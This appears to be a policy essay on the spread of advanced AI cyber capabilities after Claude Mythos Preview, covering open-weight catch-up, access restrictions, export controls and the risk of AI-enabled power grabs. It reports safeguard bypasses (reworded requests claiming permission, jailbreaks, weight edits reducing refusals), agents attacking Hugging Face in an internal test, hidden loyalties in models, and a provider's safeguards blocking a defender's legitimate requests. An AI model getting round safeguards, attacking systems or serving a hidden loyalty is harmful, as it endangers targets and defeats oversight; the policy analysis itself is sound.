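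Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The maintainers of all three had fixed these flaws before Anthropic described them.

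Outside tests supported the claim of a large improvement. AISI, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, completed the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

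Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Some had used it for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On June 2 it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of these new organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

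### Finding flaws and fixing them

The first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that by May 22 the partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 400 of these. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

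Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows Anthropic's figures for "serious" flaws, meaning those of high or critical severity.

| Stage reached by May 22, 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated the flaw serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
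| They confirmed that it was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to the maintainers as serious | 530 |
| The maintainers had fixed it | 75 |

If the unchecked flaws are like the checked ones, the model had found nearly 3,900 that were real and serious. Maintainers had fixed about 2 percent of them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, found these figures suspicious. He called the project a fantastic PR move and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic says that publishing details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the software's maker 90 days to fix it before publishing, and many of those periods had only just begun. Anthropic also thinks it missed some repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. But it agrees that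 the low number of repairs partly reflects a real problem, since serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws, about 100 a day. Opus 4.7 was already on sale to the public, so defenders could do some of this work without the withheld model.

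A fix also protects only the users who have installed it. Suppose a maker learned of a flaw on April 7, took the full 90 days to repair it, and sent users the update on July 6. If an equally capable model became free to download on August 14, users would have 39 days to install the update. That is plenty of time for a web browser that updates itself, but not for a hospital that has to test every change first.

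### How long Anthropic was ahead

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests within weeks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains why the two models looked more alike than they were. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and in other tests both models scored close to the maximum. Epoch AI used about 15 tests, mostly of exploit building, and estimated that the partners' version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

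OpenAI's early release therefore ended Anthropic's control over access to part of the ability, but GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so OpenAI could still restrict its use. On June 9 Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was modestly stronger than Mythos Preview. Anthropic had written a week earlier that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to offer such abilities to everyone. The government order that suspended Fable 5 later that month also covered Mythos 5.

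By late July, four publicly released closed models had completed the 32-step attack, according to a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). The best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, though the testers had turned off the safeguards in the public versions. So about three and a half months after Anthropic's announcement, ordinary customers could buy models of roughly this ability, with safeguards.

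Open-weight models had not yet caught up. The same assessment covered Kimi K3, whose developer was about to publish its weights. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. It never ran code of its own choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

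AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag implied that an open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview would appear between August and November. In June, Anthropic predicted that many companies would have such models within six to 12 months. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, announced the first strong candidate, GLM-5.3, on August 14, a little over four months after the Mythos announcement.

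### Did GLM-5.3 match it?

On September 29 Anthropic said that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) bases this on the company's own tests. On the Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that researchers working with GLM-5.3 also found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from a visitor's computer. A smaller version of the model, given public information about two known flaws, built an exploit for $20.40, with eight hours of work by the model and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

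Anthropic has warned Washington about open-weight models, so it has an interest in finding them dangerous. Tests by the security firm Irregular were less alarming. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multistage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. If each scenario had the same number of attempts, GLM-5.3 succeeded in at most 23 percent of them (3/13). Epoch AI gives Mythos Preview 29.2 percent on Irregular's test. The scenarios may have changed between the two tests, but GLM-5.3 was probably worse than Mythos Preview at completing long attacks.

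Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had partly relied on its memory of the original code, which helps it spot a planted change but not a flaw that was always there. Closed models also rely on memory in this way. Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws, which shows that it doesn't depend on memory alone.

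Judging by these results, GLM-5.3 probably matched Mythos Preview at turning known flaws into exploits and came fairly close in other respects. For that ability, which had improved most clearly, the adaptation period was therefore between four and six months, depending on whether it is measured to Z.ai's announcement or to Anthropic's confirmation.

The arrival of GLM-5.3 mattered more than that of GPT-5.5 because nobody can supervise everyone who has GLM-5.3's weights. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of Anthropic's simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers also altered the weights so that GLM-5.3 refused less but kept most of its ordinary abilities.

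Nobody had time to repair everything before this happened. Maintainers would have had to fix 30 flaws a day to repair the roughly 3,900 serious open-source flaws between April 7 and August 14. In the first six and a half weeks, they fixed fewer than two a day. They may have become much faster later, and the partners fixed many flaws in their own products. But these figures suggest that in a second period of the same length, doubling the number of people making repairs would help more than using a better model to find flaws.

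### Restricting a model's features

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra differently in September 2026. It classed Astra as its first model at the "critical" level of cyber danger, the highest on its scale, but still began selling it. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. On October 6 it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply to use its most capable models with fewer automatic blocks. The original Glasswing partners keep a specialised level.

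Withholding only a model's dangerous feature lets the public use the rest of the model and lets the developer earn money from it. It can also fail in more ways than withholding the whole model. When Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview, it had to check about 50 organisations and keep everyone else out. A developer that withholds only a feature has to judge millions of requests, and many requests from defenders look exactly like those from attackers.

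*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. Investigators found his files, including his résumé, on a server he used for the attacks. He was not very skilled and often gave only vague instructions, leaving the models to find the flaws and write the attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 objected once and Opus 4.5 nine times. Each time, he reworded the request and said he had permission to test the company's security. Both models were older than Astra, and their developers may have better safeguards now. But Uren, who writes a newsletter on cyber policy, points out that no safeguard can tell a criminal from a professional tester without knowing who is asking and why. Checking identities, as the new access levels do, addresses this problem better than training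 the model to refuse more often.

### The doubters

Some critics think Anthropic withheld a model that was not much more dangerous than the ones already on sale. Epoch AI's review partly supports them: it found clear evidence of a jump in the model's ability to build exploits, but no clear evidence of one in its ability to find flaws. Twenty-one large organisations reported 142 percent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262 percent more in May. The increase could come from a better model, or from partners with up to $100 million in free credits searching harder.

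The code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a difficult test for Mythos Preview because the maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five problems, of which one was a real but minor flaw and four were false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

The security start-up AISLE gave small open models the relevant pieces of code and found that some could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Understanding those flaws therefore did not require a frontier model, but the test doesn't show that a small model would have found them, because someone had already chosen where to look. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections and ten contain a serious flaw. A small model that examines every section might catch eight of the ten but also wrongly suspect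 5 percent of the others. Maintainers with little time would then have to read about 500 false reports to find the eight true ones. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws was its lower rate of false alarms, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by building an exploit.

Uren raised a different objection in June 2026, arguing that open models had made the debate moot. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had just warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could stop criminals from gaining the means to carry out such attacks. He argued that ordinary hacking did not need a frontier model, that people could easily remove an open model's safeguards, and that governments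 should prepare for a world where everyone can run something like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

He was right about the trend, but his evidence concerned ordinary attacks. Kimi 2.5, the open model he discussed, was weaker than closed models at finding and exploiting flaws, the skill that made Mythos Preview unusual. In June no open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview at this, so defenders could still benefit from the remaining weeks. His advice to spend less effort on restricting models and more on securing computers is close to Toner's.

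Lambert went further in early October, writing that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more attacks but no sudden change in the level of danger. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had been free to download for over a month and little had happened. After the wave of software flaws later that month, he said he largely stood by this but was nervous, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word.

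One weakness of his comparison is that defenders had already spent months using Mythos Preview and other models to make repairs when GLM-5.3 appeared. Few attacks in September might mean that the danger was never great, or that those repairs worked. A rise in newly discovered flaws doesn't prove that attackers are winning either, since defenders who search harder also find more. Lambert points out that an attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to build a website and get people to visit it. The best evidence would compare the number of successful attacks through flaws that the partners fixed with the number through similar flaws that they didn't.

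### Chip export controls

Governments could lengthen the next adaptation period by making it harder for other developers to catch up. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Toner thinks such controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but that it is much more realistic to use them to limit how many developers can build the enormous clusters that frontier models need.

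The faster training efficiency improves, the shorter this advantage lasts. Suppose controls leave a developer with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the controls delay the developer's reaching any given capability by about 15 months. If it improves sixtyfold a year, the delay is less than seven months. Distillation or smuggled chips would shorten the delay further. GLM-5.3 came from a Chinese company while American controls were in force, so the controls did not keep the lag from being short, although it might have been even shorter without them.

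Chip companies sometimes make their own replacement argument, that if America refuses to sell chips to a country, China will offer the same deal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner discussed this argument and reports that the United Arab Emirates would receive hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips. Wiblin objected that China cannot make the chips, and Toner agreed. If they are right, refusing a deal would reduce the buyer's computing power, at least until Chinese factories improve.

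Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want chips that report their location and stop working if someone moves them without permission. Toner doubts that this would stop terrorists, who need few chips. She finds it more promising as a way for the United States and China to check that both are keeping an agreement about their largest systems.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold limits a rule to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, which spares small developers. But a fixed threshold cannot consistently cover models at a given level of danger, because later models can reach the same capability with less compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not the DeepSeek model that matched its score three months later.

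A government could lower the threshold as methods improve. But if efficiency rises sixfold a year, a threshold that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP has to fall about 200-fold in three years, to 5 × 10²², to keep covering models of the same capability. The rule would then also cover many developers whose models pose no special danger.

Another weakness is that a regulator who looks only at large initial training runs can miss improvements made later. The Italian technology firm noze, in *GLM-5.3* (2026), quotes Z.ai as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Toner had worried that someone might discover a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. GLM-5.2 had been free to download since June, so anyone with Z.ai's methods and enough compute might have been able to make similar improvements to it.

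A threshold works better as a trigger for testing than as a ban. Testers of the largest new models can warn defenders about an ability before smaller developers have it, so defenders can start adapting earlier.

### Limits on open release

A ban on publishing the weights of models with certain abilities could lengthen the lag the most, because the lag is short mainly when a few well-funded companies give their models away. The ban would have to be enforced in every country with a capable developer, since an American ban would not have stopped Z.ai. The United States could suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Anthropic still controlled the weights, but no government can recall GLM-5.3 now that its weights are public.

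Falling costs make such an agreement harder to keep, because more developers could break it and a single publication ends the restriction for everyone. Suppose each developer able to train a certain dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of publishing it in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one publishes it that year is 41 percent with five developers and 88 percent with 20.

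*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It adds that limits block good uses as well as bad ones. This is a serious drawback in cyber defence. A small company that Anthropic did not choose for Glasswing can download GLM-5.3 and check its own code, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. The case for a limit is therefore stronger where wide access does little to help defenders, which is one reason Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang chose expert virology for their proposed ban.

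### Checks on physical steps

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear controls took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Enriched uranium is hard to make and hard to hide, and copying model weights requires no such material.

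Some attacks, however, have a physical step. Even with perfect instructions for making a virus, a person needs materials and equipment. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Toner includes such screening in her list of defences for an adaptation period.

Cheaper training weakens the screening of DNA orders less than it weakens the other checks, because screening works the same way whether the customer used a frontier model, a stolen one or a textbook. But if more people can get expert help, more will probably attempt an attack, and a good model might help them disguise an order or find a supplier that doesn't screen. Governments would have to make screening universal, since an attacker needs only one careless supplier. This is hard, but there are far fewer DNA suppliers to regulate than people with a computer.

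Cyberattacks have no comparable step. An attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection, so the defence has to be in the target's own systems.

### Which dangers defenders can fix in time

Four to six months is long enough to repair a flaw in a browser or a large cloud service, because the maker employs engineers and can send updates to most users at once. It is often too short for a power station or a water plant. Operators may leave known flaws in place for years because they can't interrupt the service or the company that wrote the software has closed. Anthropic advises organisations not to rely on repairs alone. They can require a second proof of identity at login, close off unused parts of a network, and keep records that reveal intruders. These steps protect against undiscovered flaws, and organisations can take them before a dangerous model exists.

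Defences against disease mostly take longer. In six months a government could buy masks, plan how to distribute them and perhaps expand its monitoring for new outbreaks. It would be very unlikely to develop a universal flu vaccine, another measure Toner suggests. If an open-weight model gave novices real help with a biological weapon five months after the first closed model did, the physical checks and stockpiles would have to be ready by then. For this danger, withholding a model briefly is useful mainly if governments started preparing years earlier, and a longer restriction on open release is easier to justify.

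Toner does not claim that her strategy works against AI systems that escape human control. People have long experience of adapting to criminals who use new tools, but no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Withholding a model from customers also does little to reduce this danger if the developer keeps running it. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before the company had released the model that led the attack.

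## The danger of power in few hands, and other possible holders

A developer that withholds a model from its customers can still use the model itself. The better it keeps a dangerous ability from others, the closer it comes to being the only one that has it. This is the problem with the fifth premise of Anthropic's argument, that a careful developer holding powerful AI does not create an equal danger. Even if a company prevented every accident and turned away every terrorist, its leaders, or whoever replaced them, could still use its models to take power.

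Forethought, a research organisation that studies how very advanced AI could change society, describes the extreme case in its essay *AGI and World Government*. If AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could decide what happens next for the whole world. The project might give up this power, for instance by publishing the model or handing the weights to political leaders, but that would be its own choice. The essay calls this scenario speculative and says its likelihood depends on how fast and how concentrated the progress is.

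### How AI could help a small group seize power

A coup normally needs many helpers. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the country running, so it can fail if enough of them refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), another Forethought publication, explains how advanced AI could remove this protection through AI staff loyal to their leaders, hidden loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to advanced AI.

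A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Heads of government and generals are in the best position to do this, but a company's leaders could do something similar inside the company. Anthropic's founders currently depend on more than 5,000 employees, who can object in public or resign, as Jacob Coxon did. If AI did most of the work, the founders could ignore the employees. This would remove one of the few checks on how the founders use their models, though it would not give them control of a country.

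A model has a hidden loyalty if its developer trained it to serve one person while appearing to serve everybody. It would behave well in tests, so an army might put it in charge of drones or computer networks, where it could act for that person at a decisive moment. If it also helped to train later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Safety-focused companies run this risk because they sell to governments and use AI to build AI. Their alignment methods could make a model pursue a secret aim as reliably as a good one, so their skill at alignment is no protection. A few engineers with control over training, or a spy among them, might be able to plant the loyalty without the chief executive's involvement.

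Exclusive access means only a small group can use AI with superhuman skill at designing weapons, planning, persuading people or hacking. This danger is greater with a safety-focused company than with a careless one, because restricting release deliberately creates exclusive access. Anthropic alone chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Nobody could have seized a country with that model, but a company that restricted a far stronger one in the same way would have far more power.

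Davidson and colleagues want developers to include rules against helping with coups in the instructions that govern their models, and to enforce those rules on their own staff. They also propose audits for hidden loyalties and want developers to share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They say governments should set rules for their own use of AI, watch frontier developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

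Anthropic has adopted parts of this. Its constitution names the company's own staff as possible culprits in a seizure of power, and METR's evaluators now work inside the company. But six evaluators could easily miss a deliberately hidden loyalty. If each audit had a 40 percent chance of finding one, using three independent audits instead of one would reduce the chance of missing it from 60 percent to about 22 percent (0.6³). Three audits by the same method might do little better than one, so auditors need different methods as well as different employers.

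The advice to share strong systems conflicts with the advice to keep dangerous ones from spreading. One compromise would be to give several regulators and rival developers access to a model without publishing its weights. This would weaken the developer's monopoly without giving the model to criminals, although each extra party with access could misuse it or let someone else do so.

### What the company uses and what the public sees

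By Amodei's account, Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. During that time, its staff could use abilities that most outsiders could not use and, until April, did not know about.

A four-month gap between a company's internal and public models will matter more if AI speeds up research. At three times the ordinary pace, the company would be using AI a year of ordinary progress ahead of what its customers had. Governments that learned about AI from public products would be preparing for less capable models than the company was already using.

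Even after a closed model's release, only the company has full access to it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that those with full access can build the next model faster, so he expects their advantage to grow. A developer can also switch off its own safeguards, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

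A law that applies only once a company releases a model does not cover the models it uses internally. Developers would need to report what their internal models can do, who may use them without safeguards, and how much computing power they devote to them.

### Giving everyone access

Howard would deal with concentrated power by spreading it. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can for a computer or a pen, so a law that demands safe models ends up keeping almost everyone away from the full versions. He expects this restriction to fail, because people who want power will steal the weights, pay about $100 million to train their own model, or get jobs in the companies and agencies that control access.

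Howard would instead regulate how AI is used. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks first. If it turned out that a desktop DNA printer could make a dangerous virus, governments would secure the printers. He admits this would be a big job but thinks it would be smaller and less invasive than controlling the world's computers.

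Events have supported parts of Howard's argument. Outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day of its announcement, and an open-weight model matched some of its abilities within months. But he also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was still unreleased, so rules covering only finished products would not have applied to it.

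A more recent advocate is Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist who was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and considers concentrated power the greatest risk. *Plural AI* (Naam, 2026) compares AI with the printing press and the internet rather than with nuclear weapons, and quotes Pope Alexander VI's 1501 warning that it was necessary to keep full control of the presses. Naam thinks several competing closed developers are much safer than one, and that open-weight models add protection. He also wants people to use each developer's AI to check the others', which could help expose hidden loyalties.

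Hugging Face's response to the July attack illustrates his point about defenders. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models but still won’t sign* reports that the company first asked a commercial frontier model for help defending itself, but the provider's safeguards blocked its requests. It then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

If powerful AI is widely distributed, a few attackers may do more harm than many defenders can undo. Suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly virus if a model made it possible. Among 500 million users there would be 50 such people, whereas a few hundred vetted organisations might employ none. Naam accepts that every technology causes damage, and he expects software break-ins to get worse before defenders gain the advantage. But he thinks the proposed controls also risk totalitarianism.

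Naam says he would change his mind if he really believed that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk." Carlsmith, who puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, believes something close to that. So they disagree largely about a fact, and alarming evidence about AI escaping control could lead them to agree. But Naam's condition seems to exclude a pandemic that a person starts with a model's help, so evidence about biological weapons might not change his mind.

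### Government control

The best reason to give a government the final decision is that voters can remove it, whereas they cannot remove Anthropic's founders. This reason fits Carlsmith's view that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. Governments also have intelligence services that could help protect model weights. A government could own the strongest models outright, or require developers to get a licence before training or releasing them.

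Howard fears that a licensing board could be the most powerful group in the world, and that established companies would learn to control it. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, has long warned that professions and industries threatened by AI will use a regulator to protect themselves from it. Government ownership raises the risk of a coup, because a head of government who controlled the best AI would also command an army.

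Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects the American government to take control anyway. In *Locked Down*, he calls this securitisation, meaning that officials come to treat a technology as a matter of national security and restrict it accordingly. Developers can tell officials only that few people will get past a model's safeguards or that copying the model will take time, and he thinks no intelligence official will be satisfied with that.

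Leicht also argues that the comparison with the printing press fails, because a modern state can control the chips, data centres and investors that AI depends on, while no government was strong enough to stop the spread of early presses. A government could also use advanced AI to watch slower developers and stop them from catching up, which would make its control last. Since he regards some control as inevitable, he wants to divide it between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside bodies.

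This is more attractive than unchecked control, but Congress would have to set it up before a crisis. By Leicht's own account, officials have so far relied on improvised orders and informal pressure, and developers have mostly gone along with them. Two disputes in 2026 are examples of this.

### Anthropic's disputes with Washington

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. On February 27 President Trump told government agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a ban on commercial activity between military contractors and the company. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply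 Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Hegseth allowed six months for another provider to take over Anthropic's work.

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Anthropic sued in March. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company that month, but in April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's measures in a second case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

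In late August Lin permanently blocked the designation in her case. She found that the government had no legal power to "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views." The Pentagon's Emil Michael replied that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The ruling also could not restore Anthropic's military business. MeriTalk notes that it does not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and that Michael said in June that the move to other systems was about two-thirds complete.

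Anthropic's refusal matters to the danger of coups because fully autonomous weapons would replace soldiers, who can refuse an unlawful order. A company that refuses to supply such weapons is a check on the government, but a weak one if the government can go to a competitor. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI within hours, but the replacement was only partial, and moving the Pentagon's systems took months. A limit like Anthropic's would have to bind every supplier, by law or by agreement among them, to do more than delay the government.

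In the second dispute, the government acted against a model that was already on sale. On June 10, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on a new essay in which Amodei wrote that the release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed". Two days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not require a complete shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. But it covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

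Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable 5 had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases. It still supported a power to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts.

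These are Anthropic's descriptions of evidence that the government did not publish, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials overreacted. The government withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

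A single letter took Fable 5 away from hundreds of millions of people. This supports Naam's warning against relying on one source of AI, especially for users outside the United States. The order did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using the models, so while it lasted, it left the models' capabilities in fewer hands. Anthropic holds its models only on terms that its government accepts, so anyone who trusts it with powerful AI also has to consider who might govern the United States in future.

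### One merged Western project

If competition makes developers careless, governments could merge them into one project. The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this, because a single team has nobody to race against. A merger might also improve security, since a thief looking for a frontier model can choose the worst-protected developer. If three companies each have a 10 percent chance of having their weights stolen, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 27 percent (1 − 0.9³). A merged project would reduce the risk of theft if its own chance were below 27 percent.

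Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds these advantages uncertain. A single Western project would still have to compete with China, which might respond by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal the model weights. Combining all the West's computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause, but bureaucracy could slow the project. Leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to stop when they needed to.

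The project would more clearly concentrate power. No rival company would have people with both the knowledge and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would fall further behind. It would probably also work very closely with the government. A small group could plant a hidden loyalty in its models with less fear that an outside expert would find it.

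Governments could give such a project an independent board, or let many companies sell access to its models. Forethought doubts these checks would last, because the project could abandon them once it was powerful enough, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling its products to survive. It tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it stresses that no one should be very confident either way.

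The case for a merger is therefore strongest for someone who thinks theft or loss of control is much more likely than a coup. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralising AI unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to protect any central project against coups from the start.

### An international body

An international body could prevent any one country from controlling the strongest AI. It might run its own laboratory or, more modestly, stop anyone from building models above an agreed limit. MIRI, a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft agreement for the second approach in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the compute used in training. Members would track AI chips and inspect how their owners used them.

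The draft would also prohibit some research, because better methods would let developers train stronger models even under a fixed compute limit. To keep capabilities from advancing, the body would have to keep lowering the limit or prevent people from discovering better methods. Inspectors would find it much harder to check what researchers are thinking about than to count chips.

MIRI's proposal answers the replacement argument more fully than any other arrangement here. If every capable country took part, no developer could say that someone else would build superintelligence anyway. But MIRI acknowledges in its draft that the political will does not yet exist, and one large country could undo much of the agreement's effect by staying out. A body that could inspect every data centre would itself have great power. It would be less dangerous than an international laboratory, because inspectors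 would not hold the models and member states could share decisions about punishing violators.

### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Critics also suspect that Anthropic supports regulation to keep competitors out. The dispute became public in July 2026, when officials were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter against "premature restrictions". They warned that restrictions would push development abroad and concentrate AI in a few providers. AI Central's *Cui Bono* reports that the signatories grew from 25 to more than 270 in two weeks. OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic never did.

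The signatories had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Palantir had just announced plans to build such models with Nvidia for the American government. Many start-ups depend on open models because they are cheaper. In *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, Constantin (2026) notes that Anthropic had made much the same case against restrictions in June, when they targeted its own model.

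In his reply, which IT-Online's *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights* (2026) reproduces at length, Amodei said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals. His opposition to the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly counts against the simplest version of the charge. He disagreed with the letter's claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access favours defenders.

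His five principles for legislation, from November, help show who would pay. The table lists them as reported by the Greek outlet InfoCom, with the likely effect of each rule in the right-hand column.

| Proposed rule | Who would probably bear most of the cost |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments for internal training and use as well as release | Every frontier developer, with small ones paying more for their size |
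| Mandatory tests by government bodies or licensed outsiders | Open-weight developers whose models have dangerous capabilities |
| Evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's | The companies with the most secrets |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve later ones | Whoever is ahead |
| Power to stop training or use when capabilities outrun safeguards | Whoever is ahead, and anyone with weak safeguards |

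Several of these rules would burden a leading developer more than those behind it. The waiting period is the clearest case, and a regulator could extend it considerably, according to a passage quoted in Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have obeyed the rules, and he would let American states pass stricter laws. A company seeking protection from lawsuits and state regulators would oppose both provisions.

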